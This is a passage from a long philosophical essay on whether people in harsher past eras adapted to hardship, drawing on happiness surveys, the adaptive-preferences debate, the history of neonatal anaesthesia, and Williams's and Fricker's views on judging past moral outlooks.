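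*Life (Evaluation), HIV/AIDS, and Death in Africa* (2009), by Angus Deaton, Jane Fortson and Robert Tortora, uses Gallup surveys from sub-Saharan Africa, where large numbers of people had lost an immediate family member in the previous twelve months. These deaths had little effect on how people rated their lives on Gallup's ladder scale, but a much larger effect on whether they reported sadness or depression.

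Reports of sadness suggest that people in these countries had not got used to death, or at least not fully, though a researcher with only the ladder ratings might have concluded that they had. Where most families have lost someone, people may count bereavement as part of an ordinary life, so that it hardly lowers their rating even though it hurts. Deaton and his colleagues did not claim to know which measure was correct. Their results cover the deaths of parents and spouses as well as children, and do not show whether a death hurts as much in these countries as where it is rarer. But if bereaved parents in 1750 had been asked the ladder question, their answers might have left out much of their grief.

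### Satisfied communities with little money

Researchers can survey people who live with few possessions today, unlike people in the past. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Only 64% of the households had any cash income, according to Neuroscience News. At most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 per person a year. Yet people rated their life satisfaction at 6.8 out of 10 on average, a score that, according to Big Think, usually occurs only in countries with an income per head above $40,000.

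The averages ranged from 5.1 at the least satisfied site to more than 8 at four others. This spread, like the differences between countries, is evidence against complete adaptation. In McGill University's *Survey of people living in small, rural communities around the world*, Christopher Barrington-Leigh, one of the researchers, stresses that people's relations with each other and with other living things strongly affect how they see their lives. If that explains the high averages, villagers with good neighbours may never have missed what money buys, and so had no hardship to get used to.

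People in the slums of Calcutta were less satisfied. *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2001) reports interviews with 83 people there, including sex workers and people who slept on the pavement. They rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 is neutral.

| Question | Mean |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole | 1.93 |
| Morality | 2.56 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Family | 2.50 |
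| Friends | 2.40 |
| Income | 2.12 |

Students at Calcutta University rated their lives at 2.43. The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes these figures as evidence that money can matter relatively little for well-being. The poor respondents' high scores for family and morality do not show adaptation to poverty, because a poor person can have a loving family and a clear conscience. Their scores for income and food are more relevant, and these were also above neutral, which is surprising among people so poor. Yet the same people rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral.

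The average also combines very different groups. In *Beyond Money* (2004), Diener and Martin Seligman converted results from many studies to a seven-point scale with four as neutral. Both Calcutta groups were very poor, but slum dwellers scored 4.6 while pavement dwellers, who had no home at all, scored 2.9. A later study by Biswas-Diener and Diener, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, used interviews with 186 homeless people in Calcutta, California and Oregon. This time Calcutta's pavement dwellers were satisfied on average, while both American groups were slightly dissatisfied. With samples this small, the results depend a good deal on whom the interviewers happen to meet. In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, an article for an Indian magazine, Biswas-Diener warned that the findings do not support romantic ideas about the "noble poor".

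Most of these results are life evaluations, so people may have felt worse than their ratings suggest. A few studies also used other measures. World Database of Happiness' *Study Biswas-Diener et al. (2005)* describes research on three non-industrial cultures in which interviewers also tested whether Maasai could recall more good events than bad ones, and collected reports from Inughuit of Greenland on how they felt at particular moments. Historians have no comparable data for a village in 1750.

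None of these communities lives just as people did in the past. The description of *Replication data for "High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies"* places them on the fringes of industrialised societies, and many have some access to vaccines, schools and markets. Two of the sites were in Ghana and Nepal, where fewer than one child in twenty now dies before the age of five. Before 1800, roughly half of all children in much of the world died before they grew up. We can therefore learn from the surveys about life with little money, but much less about life with frequent child deaths and untreated disease. Many people in the past were also serfs, servants or slaves, and answers from a community that manages its own land are a poor guide to how they felt.

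Someone in a remote village today has also probably seen a city or a film and can compare her life with what she saw, which the woman of 1750 could not do. This could make today's villagers less satisfied than their ancestors were, and the surveys would then understate how content people used to be.

### Estimating mood from old books

Psychologists and economists have also looked for past happiness in print. For *Historical analysis of national subjective wellbeing using millions of digitized books* (2019), Thomas Hills, Eugenio Proto, Daniel Sgroi and Chanuki Seresinhe used books that Google had scanned from Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy, going back to 1820. Their method relies on lists of words that present-day volunteers have rated from unpleasant to pleasant. For each country and year, they calculated

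index = Σ (pleasantness of a word × that word's share of all the rated words)

Suppose only two words were rated, "joy" at 8 and "grave" at 2. If authors used them equally often, the index would be 5. If they used "joy" three times as often as "grave", it would be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5.

The index fell during major wars, and the researchers estimated that one year less of war raised it as much as a 30% increase in national income. From the 1970s on, it moved broadly in line with life satisfaction in European surveys. To allow for changes in what words meant, the researchers repeated the analysis with words whose use had stayed stable, and checked the results against newspapers and magazines.

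The overlap with the surveys covers only the last few decades, and the surveys would be a doubtful guide if people had been rescaling. In 2015, Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds also showed that scientific writing took up a growing share of Google's collection during the twentieth century. A collection with more chemistry and fewer love stories will score differently even if readers feel the same. Counting words also misses irony and treats "not happy" much like "happy".

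A more basic limitation is that the method detects changes, so it can't show how much people suffered from hardships that were always present. A war shows up in the index because it begins and ends. Toothache that affected half the population every year would cause no dip, whether people had stopped minding it or suffered from it constantly. The people who wrote books in 1820 also seldom had the hardest lives.

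### Suffering that comes from rules about feeling

In *The Navigation of Feeling* (2001), the historian William Reddy proposed a different way to compare eras, which was to judge each society's rules about emotion by how much emotional suffering they cause. He argued that every society has rules about what people should feel and show, and teaches them through ceremonies, manners and approved ways of speaking. He called such a set of rules an emotional regime. Someone who says "I forgive you" describes a feeling and also tries to bring it about. If the attempt fails, her feelings conflict with the rules. Reddy called an acute conflict of this kind emotional suffering.

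The death of Wallington's daughter, for example, would have hurt him under any rules, but his religion added the fear that his grief was a sin. A stricter regime causes more of this second kind of pain, especially if it leaves people no friendship or private gathering where they can ignore the rules. Reddy used the idea to explain how the French revolutionaries' demand for sincere feeling made people afraid that others would judge their feelings insincere.

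His measure has the advantage of not depending on what an era regarded as a good life. But it leaves out suffering that occurs under any rules, such as toothache, and it misses people who have absorbed a harsh rule so completely that they no longer feel any conflict with it. Barbara Rosenwein, a historian of the Middle Ages, objected that an era seldom has a single set of rules, because a monastery, a court and a village can each have its own. Comparing whole centuries would then require knowing how many people lived under each set, which nobody knows for most centuries.

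### Which hardships became easier to bear

Being used to a hardship probably helped most when the hardship was a lack of possessions that nobody nearby had either. The small-scale societies suggest this, although part of the explanation may be that people there did not need those things. The body can also adjust to some discomforts. Korean women who dived for seafood in thin cotton suits could tolerate colder water than other women before they began to shiver. Physiologists found that the divers lost this tolerance within a few years of switching to wetsuits in the late 1970s. Someone who grew up in an unheated house may have felt the cold less than a modern visitor would, though a person who shivers less may still be uncomfortable.

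There is little sign that familiarity helped parents much when they lost a child they had come to know, given how much grief the diaries and Napier's notes record. The death of a baby in its first days may have hurt some parents less, but the best evidence is a few remarks like Josselin's, and he was a father. Mothers left far fewer diaries, and may have felt differently after carrying the child for nine months. Severe recurring pain does not seem to have become easy to live with either, since people went through terrible operations to end it.

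There is hardly any evidence about moderate, lasting pain, because few people went to a surgeon for it and diarists had little to record about it. There is also hardly any about the hunger of people who could not write, or about what dying children went through. It is therefore uncertain whether the village woman suffered less from her bad tooth because she was used to such pain. If one of her three dead children was eight years old, as Mary Josselin was, it would be unsafe to assume that she grieved less because her neighbours had buried children too.

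## Does contentment with harsh conditions make a life good?

Suppose that the village woman really was content, and was not just being brave in front of the traveller. Many philosophers and economists would still hesitate to call her life good on that ground alone, because people can become content with very little when they have no choice. This is the problem of adaptive preferences, and the argument based on it has four steps:

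1. People who live in deprivation for a long time come to want little, and are often satisfied with what they have.
2. A measure of welfare based on satisfaction, or on whether people get what they want, therefore counts them as well off.
3. They are not well off.
4. So the measure is wrong.

### The fox and the widows

The political theorist Jon Elster's standard example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox is no worse off without the grapes. Elster asked why people's wants should decide what they get when the available options have already shaped those wants. He also objected that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy people, and a utilitarian could not tell a government what to do.

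The economist Amartya Sen used figures from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and the illnesses it causes. A government that used these answers to set priorities would treat the men first.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished until they learned about other ways of living from a government programme. She also described Vasanti, whose husband beat her for years. Vasanti thought the beatings were painful and bad, but believed they were part of a woman's lot.

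The fox no longer wanted the grapes, whereas Vasanti presumably still wanted the beatings to stop and had only given up expecting it. The widows' answers fit either pattern, since the women may have felt well enough, or they may have felt ill and thought it too ordinary to mention.

The research on adaptation only partly supports the first step of the argument. In the German panel, people who became poor stayed less satisfied for as long as they were poor, so their answers reflected their poverty, though perhaps not fully. The third step is also open to dispute. A hedonist would say that if a malnourished woman truly feels fine, her malnutrition is bad for her only because of its effects, such as an early death that deprives her of years she would have enjoyed. Someone who thinks it is bad for her regardless of its effects already rejects hedonism and doesn't need adaptive preferences to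 refute it.

### Correcting people's preferences or setting them aside

Some critics would still measure welfare by satisfaction, but count it only when people acquired it in the right way. Elster objected to how the fox in the fable came to believe that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, because his mind changed without his noticing. If the fox had admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for some sweeter fruit lower down, Elster would have called this character planning and not objected.

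This test is of little use for judging people who have never known anything else. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster was thinking of someone who finds it painful to want what she cannot have, and escapes the pain by rejecting what she wanted. The village woman never wanted a dentist, so she had no such pain to escape.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed a broader test in 1996. He identified welfare with authentic happiness, which includes satisfaction with one's life. A person's satisfaction is authentic if she would still be satisfied after learning the facts that matter to her, and if she holds her values autonomously and not just through indoctrination or manipulation. The malnourished women in India do not seem to pass, since they saw their condition differently once they knew more.

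The village woman is a harder case because it is unclear which facts she would need to know for her satisfaction to be authentic. If she had to know about antibiotics, nobody's satisfaction in 1750 was authentic. Requiring autonomy can also rule out too many people's satisfaction. She learned her values from her parents and the parish church, but people today did not choose their upbringing either.

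Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks it is a mistake to judge welfare by what people would want under idealized conditions, such as being better informed. He argues that a theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why someone who has adapted to oppression may be doing badly, even if she gets the little she has learned to ask for. One can imagine a woman who has given up any wish to go to school but still wants money of her own, which schooling would have helped her earn. We can tell from her remaining wants that she lacks something, without asking what she would want if she were better informed.

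Sen and Nussbaum instead assess people by their capabilities, what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum also judges which preferences to trust by their content. She discusses videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women their options. If the videos had taught women that they should stay indoors all day or that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call the change progress, however carefully the women had thought about it. In her view, we approve of the videos because we already believe that self-respect and earning a living are good.

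Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures can agree on a list of central capabilities, which she suggests will include nourishment, bodily health and emotional attachments. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that this approach may be circular. The list is supposed to come from discussion among people whose preferences are reliable, but on Nussbaum's test, preferences are reliable only if they favour what is on the list.

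The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences by whether they are compatible with basic flourishing, but she does not assume that people who hold adaptive preferences are irrational. If a mother cannot get more food, it may make sense for her to go hungry so that her children can eat. She may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to look after her when she is old.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes between preferences that are poor guides to a person's own interests and preferences that are poor guides only to what she is owed. A widow's preference for feeding her children first may accurately reflect her interests, given her options, but it is no reason to give her less medical care than a widower. Similarly, the village woman could be right that her life was good and still have had a just complaint against a landlord who let her child starve.

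### In defence of adapting

Adapting to what is possible is often sensible. Nussbaum herself says that it is usually good when an adult no longer minds that she will never be the world's best opera singer. In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner went further and argued that many preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. On his account, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects on it.

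He admitted that the right kind of reflection is difficult to define. People can endorse foolish preferences, but requiring them to know everything about the alternatives first would be too demanding. His test works well for a villager who would rather have a good harvest than see the world, but less well for Vasanti, because an upbringing that teaches a woman to expect beatings may also shape what she thinks when she reflects on them.

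Disabled people's views of their own lives provide another reason for caution. Many physically disabled people say that they are happy and value being disabled, and others often attribute this to adaptation. Barnes (2009) objects to this explanation in *Disability and adaptive preference*. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, presents Barnes's argument that the same reasoning could dismiss anyone who says she is happy to be gay or to be a woman. Most people once thought those lives inferior too, and we now think that view was wrong.

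Barnes also thinks Nussbaum's approach treats disabled people unfairly. If having a disability means lacking a central capability, a disabled person's preference for her life as it is would seem to be unreliable by definition. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that capability theorists need not exclude such preferences as a rule.

Marsh agrees with much of this but thinks that testimony supports some claims better than others. A deaf woman is well placed to know that she values her life, but if she has never heard, she cannot tell from her experience alone whether she would have been happier as a hearing person. The same limit applies to hearing people who feel sure that they would be less happy if deaf. Disabled people also disagree among themselves. Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who has found wisdom and love through living with her condition but insists that "the disorder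 itself is not good".

His distinction applies to the past. The village woman's word is good evidence that she valued her life, but poor evidence that she would have been no better off with modern medicine, which she had never experienced. A modern observer who feels certain that he could not have been happy in her village is also guessing about a life he has not led.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if typical adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. Two women might both be content to be illiterate, one because she gave up her wish to read when there was no school, and the other because she never cared for books, though she lived beside a school. If illiteracy is bad for the first woman despite her contentment, it is hard to see why it would not also be bad for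 the second. Someone who thinks it is bad for the first woman then needs a theory of why reading matters, and the history of her preference adds little to it.

The answer may also depend on when in a person's life one asks. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and objectionable from another. Suppose a girl of fifteen hopes to become a teacher, but her parents marry her to a farmer. By thirty she loves the farm and has no wish to teach. Farming may now be better for her than teaching would be, because she has become a different sort of person. But at fifteen it might have been better for her to become someone who loved teaching, so she had good reason to object to the marriage. Terlazzo thinks both judgements hold on all the most widely defended theories of welfare.

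### When preferences depend on the life one leads

The farmer's wife at least has an earlier self who could compare the two futures. Someone raised in one era never had a self from before any upbringing, so she has no such neutral point from which to compare her life with one in another era. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) examines the general problem of how to compare two lives when a person's preferences depend on which one she leads.

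In one of Bykvist's examples, a man is considering marriage. He knows that if he marries, he will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will be less exacting and wish he were married. The table uses figures from one of Bykvist's models. Positive numbers mean that the man favours a life, negative numbers that he is against it, and zero that he is indifferent.

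| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

A person choosing between two lives may find that he will prefer whichever one he doesn't choose. He could settle the question if he knew which preferences to go by, but his preferences will depend on the life he chooses.

For a woman who could grow up in either of two eras, the pattern may be reversed. These figures are invented:

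| | Attitude to village life in 1750 | Attitude to city life today |
|---|---|---|
| If she grows up in 1750 | 6 | 2 |
| If she grows up today | −3 | 7 |

A girl who grows up in a farming village of the past learns to value having her relatives nearby, sharing a faith with her neighbours and being needed on the farm. She would find modern city life lonely and godless, even if its dental care appealed to her. If the same girl grew up today, she would learn to value privacy and choosing her own work, and the village would feel like a prison. Her upbringing shapes both her life and the values by which she judges it, so people in each era can prefer their own way of life. Bykvist gives a similar example of a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose.

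The disagreement is about whole lives. Either upbringing would leave her wanting to be rid of a toothache.

Bykvist shows that two plausible principles lead to a contradiction in such cases. According to one, a life is good for a person if and only if she would be in favour of it while leading it. According to the other, which he calls Dominance, if she would prefer one of two lives whichever of them she led, that life is better for her. Now suppose that standards have risen so far that she would be hard to please today. The numbers are again Bykvist's, though he does not apply them to eras:

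| | Attitude to village life in 1750 | Attitude to city life today |
|---|---|---|
| If she grows up in 1750 | 6 | 8 |
| If she grows up today | −2 | 0 |

She prefers city life to village life in both rows, so by Dominance city life is better for her. But she would favour village life if she were living it, and would be indifferent to city life if she were living that. The other principle therefore implies that village life is good for her and city life is not, so city life cannot be better for her.

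One possible solution is to use the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Bykvist thinks this helps when people want something only on condition that they will still want it once they have it. For example, someone might lose interest in marrying if he knew he would not like being married. But ideals are usually unconditional. A person who values honesty wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has stopped caring about it. A devout villager and a secular city-dweller could therefore know all the same facts and still prefer different lives.

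Another proposal is to go by the preferences she actually has. Then village life is better for her if she grows up in the village, and city life is better if she grows up in the city, so we can't use the proposal to decide which upbringing would be better for her. If we instead judge every possible life by the preferences people have in the world as it is, the answer no longer varies with her upbringing, but we would be judging a life by attitudes that the person leading it would not have.

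Bykvist also rejects combining the attitudes she would have under both upbringings. Suppose that one upbringing would make her hate both lives, at −20 each, and the other would make her love both, at 20 each. Adding these attitudes gives each life a total of zero, although she would hate one of them while leading it and love the other. Looking only at which life she prefers would be just as wrong, since she is indifferent between them under either upbringing.

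Another suggestion is to deduct points for regret, based on how much more the village woman favours the best alternative to her life. If she rates her own life at 20 and a blissful alternative at 100, the deduction is 80 and her life scores −60. A life she loves would then be bad for her only because she knows of a better one. Bykvist answers that any regret she feels already affects what she thinks of her life as a whole, and that missing out on something good is not in itself bad. If he is right, her life does not become bad just because a modern life would have pleased her more.

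His own solution is to drop Dominance and compare what a person would think of each life while leading it. In the marriage case, the comparison is between −2 and 6, so the man should stay single. In the table where standards have risen, village life is better, at 6 to 0. In the other table about eras, city life is slightly better, at 7 to 6.

The last of these results depends on a much stronger assumption than the others. We can rank a life that someone favours above one that she dislikes, or is indifferent to, without any common unit. To rank 7 above 6, we have to know that a point stands for the same strength of feeling in both eras, and rescaling makes this uncertain. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. That is a good reason to think the comparison makes sense, but a historian still could not make it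 precisely.

His solution also doesn't settle what to do about adaptive preferences. He assumes that unsuitable preferences, such as irrational or inauthentic ones, have already been removed. Without that assumption, a woman raised to be delighted with very little would count as better off than a woman who is mildly pleased with a great deal. He also assumes that attitudes stay the same throughout a life, but in practice they come and go. *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (Mariqueo-Russell 2023) considers the objection that desire theories give the wrong weight to fleeting desires, to long-standing ones and to changes in their strength.

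### Losing the pain or losing only the complaint

The value of contentment also depends on what adaptation has changed. Suppose after six years the village woman's tooth no longer hurts her much. Or suppose it hurts as much as ever and she still wants it to stop, but she has given up complaining and no longer counts it against her life. She might give the traveller the same answer in the two cases, but theories of welfare treat them differently.

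| Theory | The pain has faded | Only the complaint has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | She is better off | She is no better off |
| Desire theory | She is better off, because she wanted the pain to stop | She is no better off, because she still wants it to stop |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | She is better off if her happiness is informed and autonomous | She may be better off if she is more satisfied with her life and would remain so if she knew more |
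| Objective list or capabilities | She is better off in one way, but her health is still poor | She is no better off |

Sumner's theory is the exception in the last column because he counts satisfaction with one's life as part of happiness. On his theory, the woman's life would go better for her if she came to think the tooth mattered little beside her family, and would still think so if she knew about modern dentistry. This would be true even on nights when she lay awake. On the other theories, her change of mind would help only if it also eased the pain, made her happier or gave her something else she wanted.

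The theories disagree more about hardships that don't hurt. If the woman cannot read and has never wished to, a hedonist will say she has missed only the pleasure that books would have given her. A desire theorist will say she has missed nothing, unless he counts what she would want if she knew what reading was like or what it would help her get. Nussbaum thinks the woman lacks something important, however she feels about it.

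Adaptation that removes suffering may still make a life worse in other ways. If Ariès had been right that parents held back their love, a hedonist would have to weigh the grief they avoided against the joy they missed. If close attachments are on the list of things that make a life good, the weaker love would itself have been a loss, even if the parents suffered less and never knew they were missing anything.

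## Can a life judged good in its own era be cruel by the standards of another?

Suppose the village woman's life was good for her, on whichever theory of welfare is right. Someone today might still call it cruel. Strictly speaking, only people and what they do can be cruel, such as a husband or the laws people pass. A life can be cruel only in a loose sense, so the critic may mean that her life went badly, that people treated her cruelly, or that those people were to blame. These claims need different evidence, and a good life can include some cruel treatment.

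How well a person's life goes depends on what happens to them and, on most theories, on how they feel about it. Cruelty also depends on the alternatives. A practice is cruel if it causes severe suffering that the people responsible could have prevented and had no good enough reason to allow. Some people reserve the word "cruel" for those who enjoy another person's pain or are indifferent to it, and would call a well-meant practice of this kind wrong instead. Blame also depends on what the people responsible knew or should have known.

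### Three operations

In 1800, a surgeon amputates a man's crushed leg. He gives the man brandy and opium, has assistants hold him down, and cuts as fast as he can. The man is in agony, but without the operation he would probably die of infection. The surgeon is not being cruel, because he has no anaesthetic and could spare the man the pain only by letting him die.

Even in this case, it is not entirely clear what people could have done. The chemist Humphry Davy wrote in the same year that nitrous oxide seemed able to destroy pain and might be useful in surgery. Hardly anyone tried it until 1844, when an American dentist, Horace Wells, had one of his own teeth pulled under the gas. A surgeon in 1830 had no anaesthetic to give, but his profession might have had one if it had tested Davy's suggestion. It may be fair to blame the profession for this, though it would be hard to hold any one surgeon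 responsible.

The next example is surgery on premature babies in the early 1980s. The ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart, normally closes soon after birth. In premature babies it often stays open, and a surgeon may have to open the chest and tie it off. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s which found that 77% of newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant paralyses the patient without dulling pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic.

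For decades, doctors had believed that newborns could not feel pain. They also limited anaesthetics because they were concerned about side effects, according to *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses of newborn infants undergoing operation?* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988). Jeffrey Lawson had surgery in Washington in 1985 with a paralysing drug and nothing for the pain. By his mother's account, the anaesthetist later told her that Jeffrey had been too ill for strong anaesthetics, and that in any case nobody had shown that premature babies feel pain. Avoiding the risk of anaesthetics would have been sensible if babies had felt nothing.

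Kanwaljeet Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green tested the practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug for the operation. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The researchers then measured adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones, along with sugar and lactate in the blood.

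In the babies without fentanyl, stress hormones rose much more and stayed high for up to a day after surgery. These babies also needed more ventilator support and had more trouble with their circulation and metabolism. The babies given the stronger anaesthetic did better medically, although doctors had withheld such drugs to keep babies safe.

Stress hormones can also rise during surgery in unconscious patients, so a rise in adrenaline doesn't prove that a baby felt pain. The trial also had only eight babies in each group, too few to say much about complications. But newborns cry and pull away when pricked, and the trial undermined the main medical reason for ignoring this. Anand and colleagues then studied 36 newborns having various operations and found smaller hormonal responses in those who also received halothane, an anaesthetic gas. In a later study of infants having heart surgery, reported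 by The Harvard Crimson, Anand and Paul Hickey found that high doses of another opioid reduced complications and deaths.

Today, WFSA's *Paediatric Anaesthesia*, a guide from the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, lists the same operation among the common procedures for which premature babies need anaesthesia. A team that knowingly gave a baby only a paralysing drug when better drugs were available would be cruel by almost anyone's standards. The choice of drug is still difficult. *Strong Association between Inotrope Administration and Intraventricular Hemorrhage*, a study of very premature babies, describes a worry that fentanyl may harm the developing brain by lowering blood pressure. A doctor who gives less fentanyl for this reason is weighing the baby's pain against possible harm to the baby's brain.

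| Operation | The patient's pain | Could the doctors have prevented it? | Were they to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputation in 1800 | Severe | Only by not operating | No |
| Newborn without adequate anaesthesia, early 1980s | Very probably severe | Probably, at some risk | Only if they should have known better |
| The same operation, still without it, today | Very probably severe | Usually, at less risk | Yes |

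The baby feels the same in the last two rows. The 1987 trial did not make the operation any worse for babies who had already had it, but it gave people a reason to change their minds about what those babies had experienced. It also changed what doctors could reasonably do next. Even the trial would be cruel if someone repeated it now, although the eight babies who were not given fentanyl received what was then ordinary treatment.

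None of these verdicts depends on a change in moral standards. Surgeons in 1980 already thought it wrong to hurt a patient for no good reason, and they gave adults anaesthetics, but they were mistaken about which patients could feel pain.

### Judging people whose lives we could not live

The effect of a change in moral standards is easiest to see in a case where people knew the facts and had other options. Miranda Fricker's *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010) describes a schoolmaster who, a few decades earlier, regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it, did not deceive himself, and believed, like most people around him, that it was proper discipline. Everyone knew that caning hurt, and he could have kept the boys in after school instead. People now call the same act assault because they have changed their minds about what adults may do to children.

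The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such judgements can reach only so far into the past. He mocked the idea of "Kant at the court of King Arthur" disapproving of its injustices. His own view, the relativism of distance, rests on a distinction between two ways people can confront a moral outlook other than their own.

In a real confrontation, the other outlook is a real option, which means that a group of people could adopt it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality, and could afterwards make sense of having done so. Otherwise the confrontation is notional. Williams's examples of outlooks that are no longer real options are those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. People could dress as samurai and practise with swords, but the society in which such a life made sense has gone. Williams held that words such as "right" and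 "wrong" apply only in real confrontations, because judging the other outlook in a notional one lacks the connection with our own concerns that gives a judgement its point.

This differs from ordinary relativism, according to which the samurai's conduct was right for him. Williams thought we need not judge it at all. *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* notes that he also restricted his view to the past, because all living cultures now have to deal with one another, and to fairly large systems of belief. A single custom such as caning would probably not qualify. He made an exception for justice, so he allowed people today to call an ancient society unjust.

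Fricker argues that Williams's distinction does not separate the outlooks he wanted it to separate. He did not claim that we cannot judge the Victorians, yet their outlook is not a real option for us, since people today could hardly bring themselves to feel ashamed of showing their ankles or to deny women the right to vote. Williams also thought that all confrontations with living cultures were real, but a group of Western liberals could not authentically live by the outlook of a village in Yemen. Fricker also asks why the possibility of conversion should matter. Williams himself allowed that people from a culture without human sacrifice can describe it as the deliberate killing of a captive and be horrified without misunderstanding it. Fricker sees no reason why they could do this for a living culture but not for a dead one.

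Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an outlook, and argues that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. But even if Williams was right about which past outlooks we can judge, the suffering of past victims does not depend on how distant they are from us. In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Mary Midgley discussed a reported samurai custom of testing a new sword on a passing traveller. A traveller killed this way would have suffered the same harm whether or not we could live as samurai.

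Williams could accept this, because saying that the sword hurt the traveller does not yet imply that the samurai did wrong. The objection is therefore more effective for judgements of welfare than for moral ones. Still, it makes it hard to avoid judging whether the custom was cruel, since the pain was plain to anyone who watched and the samurai could have left the traveller alone. Anyone who denied that the custom was cruel would have to argue that testing a sword was a good enough reason to kill a traveller.

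### Could they have known better?

Fricker thinks that part of Williams's view survives if we apply it only to blame. She holds that blame is inappropriate when someone acts as they do because their place in history or culture left them unable to think the moral thought that would have stopped them. The schoolmaster's caning was bad, but he is not to blame if nearly everyone around him thought it right. A colleague who had already seen that it was brutal and caned boys anyway is to blame, though perhaps not much if refusing would have lost him his job. A teacher today who cannot see what is wrong with caning is also to blame, because people all around him can.

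Fricker does not excuse everyone who lived long ago. She blames Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn executed, because Tudor people had all the ideas they needed to see that a man should not kill his wife for disappointing him.

Fricker suggests a milder response than blame for times when opinion is changing. Suppose a schoolmaster complacently keeps using the cane while objections to it are becoming widely known. Blame would be too harsh because the new view is not yet routine, but he has shown a failure of imagination. Fricker calls the fitting response moral-epistemic disappointment, and notes that he might feel it about himself after he retires.

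Her condition concerns moral ignorance, but similar reasoning applies to the doctors' factual mistake. An anaesthetist who followed the textbooks in 1975 had an excuse. By 1986, when Jeffrey Lawson's mother made his case public, disappointment seems a fitting response to a doctor who saw no need to reconsider. After the trials, a doctor who still withheld pain relief without a medical reason would deserve blame.

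The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that culture excuses people so often. In a 1994 paper, she argued that much moral ignorance is affected, meaning that people choose not to know something important they could easily have found out. A free man in ancient Greece benefited from slavery and so had good reason not to examine it closely. The fact that he saw nothing wrong with it does not show that he couldn't have. She also pointed out that a culture cannot act by itself, since it lasts only because individuals choose to carry it on. Excusing our ancestors too readily may also flatter us, because it lets us forget that ordinary, decent people can do terrible things.

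Paul Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), agrees that people are to blame for their ignorance more often than we admit, but thinks Moody-Adams overstates how easy it is to know better. Aristotle had every incentive to leave slavery unexamined, yet he examined it and concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks Aristotle's social position may have kept the evidence from him, since an aristocrat had little personal contact with slaves, and slavery gave them few chances to show what they could do. A slave who has grown up believing that slavery is partly justified is an even harder case for Moody-Adams. It would be unreasonable to demand that he recognize slavery as unjustified, whether or not he is able to.

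Something similar happened in surgery on newborns. A newborn can object to pain only by crying and struggling, and the muscle relaxant prevented both. A surgeon could therefore do the operation many times without seeing any sign of pain. This partly excuses him, but everyone in the room knew that the drug paralysed the baby, so they had reason not to take its stillness as a sign that it felt no pain.

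*Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) argues that ignorance shared by a whole culture does not usually originate in a deliberate wrong, but that people can still be to blame for it, partly because of their vices. Doctors who were too proud to take mothers and nurses seriously would be an example. So blame can differ between two people in the same hospital who made the same mistake.

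### What later generations may condemn

If most earlier societies were unknowingly cruel, ours may be too. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) gives two arguments that it probably is. The wrongs he has in mind are comparable to victimizing about a million people a year, and many people share responsibility for them.

Nearly every society in history has practised slavery, torture, wars of conquest or systematic discrimination, and many of the people involved thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of being civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. By induction, our generation is very unlikely to be the first to get everything right.

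His other argument is about probability. Suppose that there are fifteen independent ways in which our society might be going terribly wrong, for example in how it treats prisoners, animals or the very poor. If we are 95% sure that each practice is acceptable, the chance that all fifteen are acceptable is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

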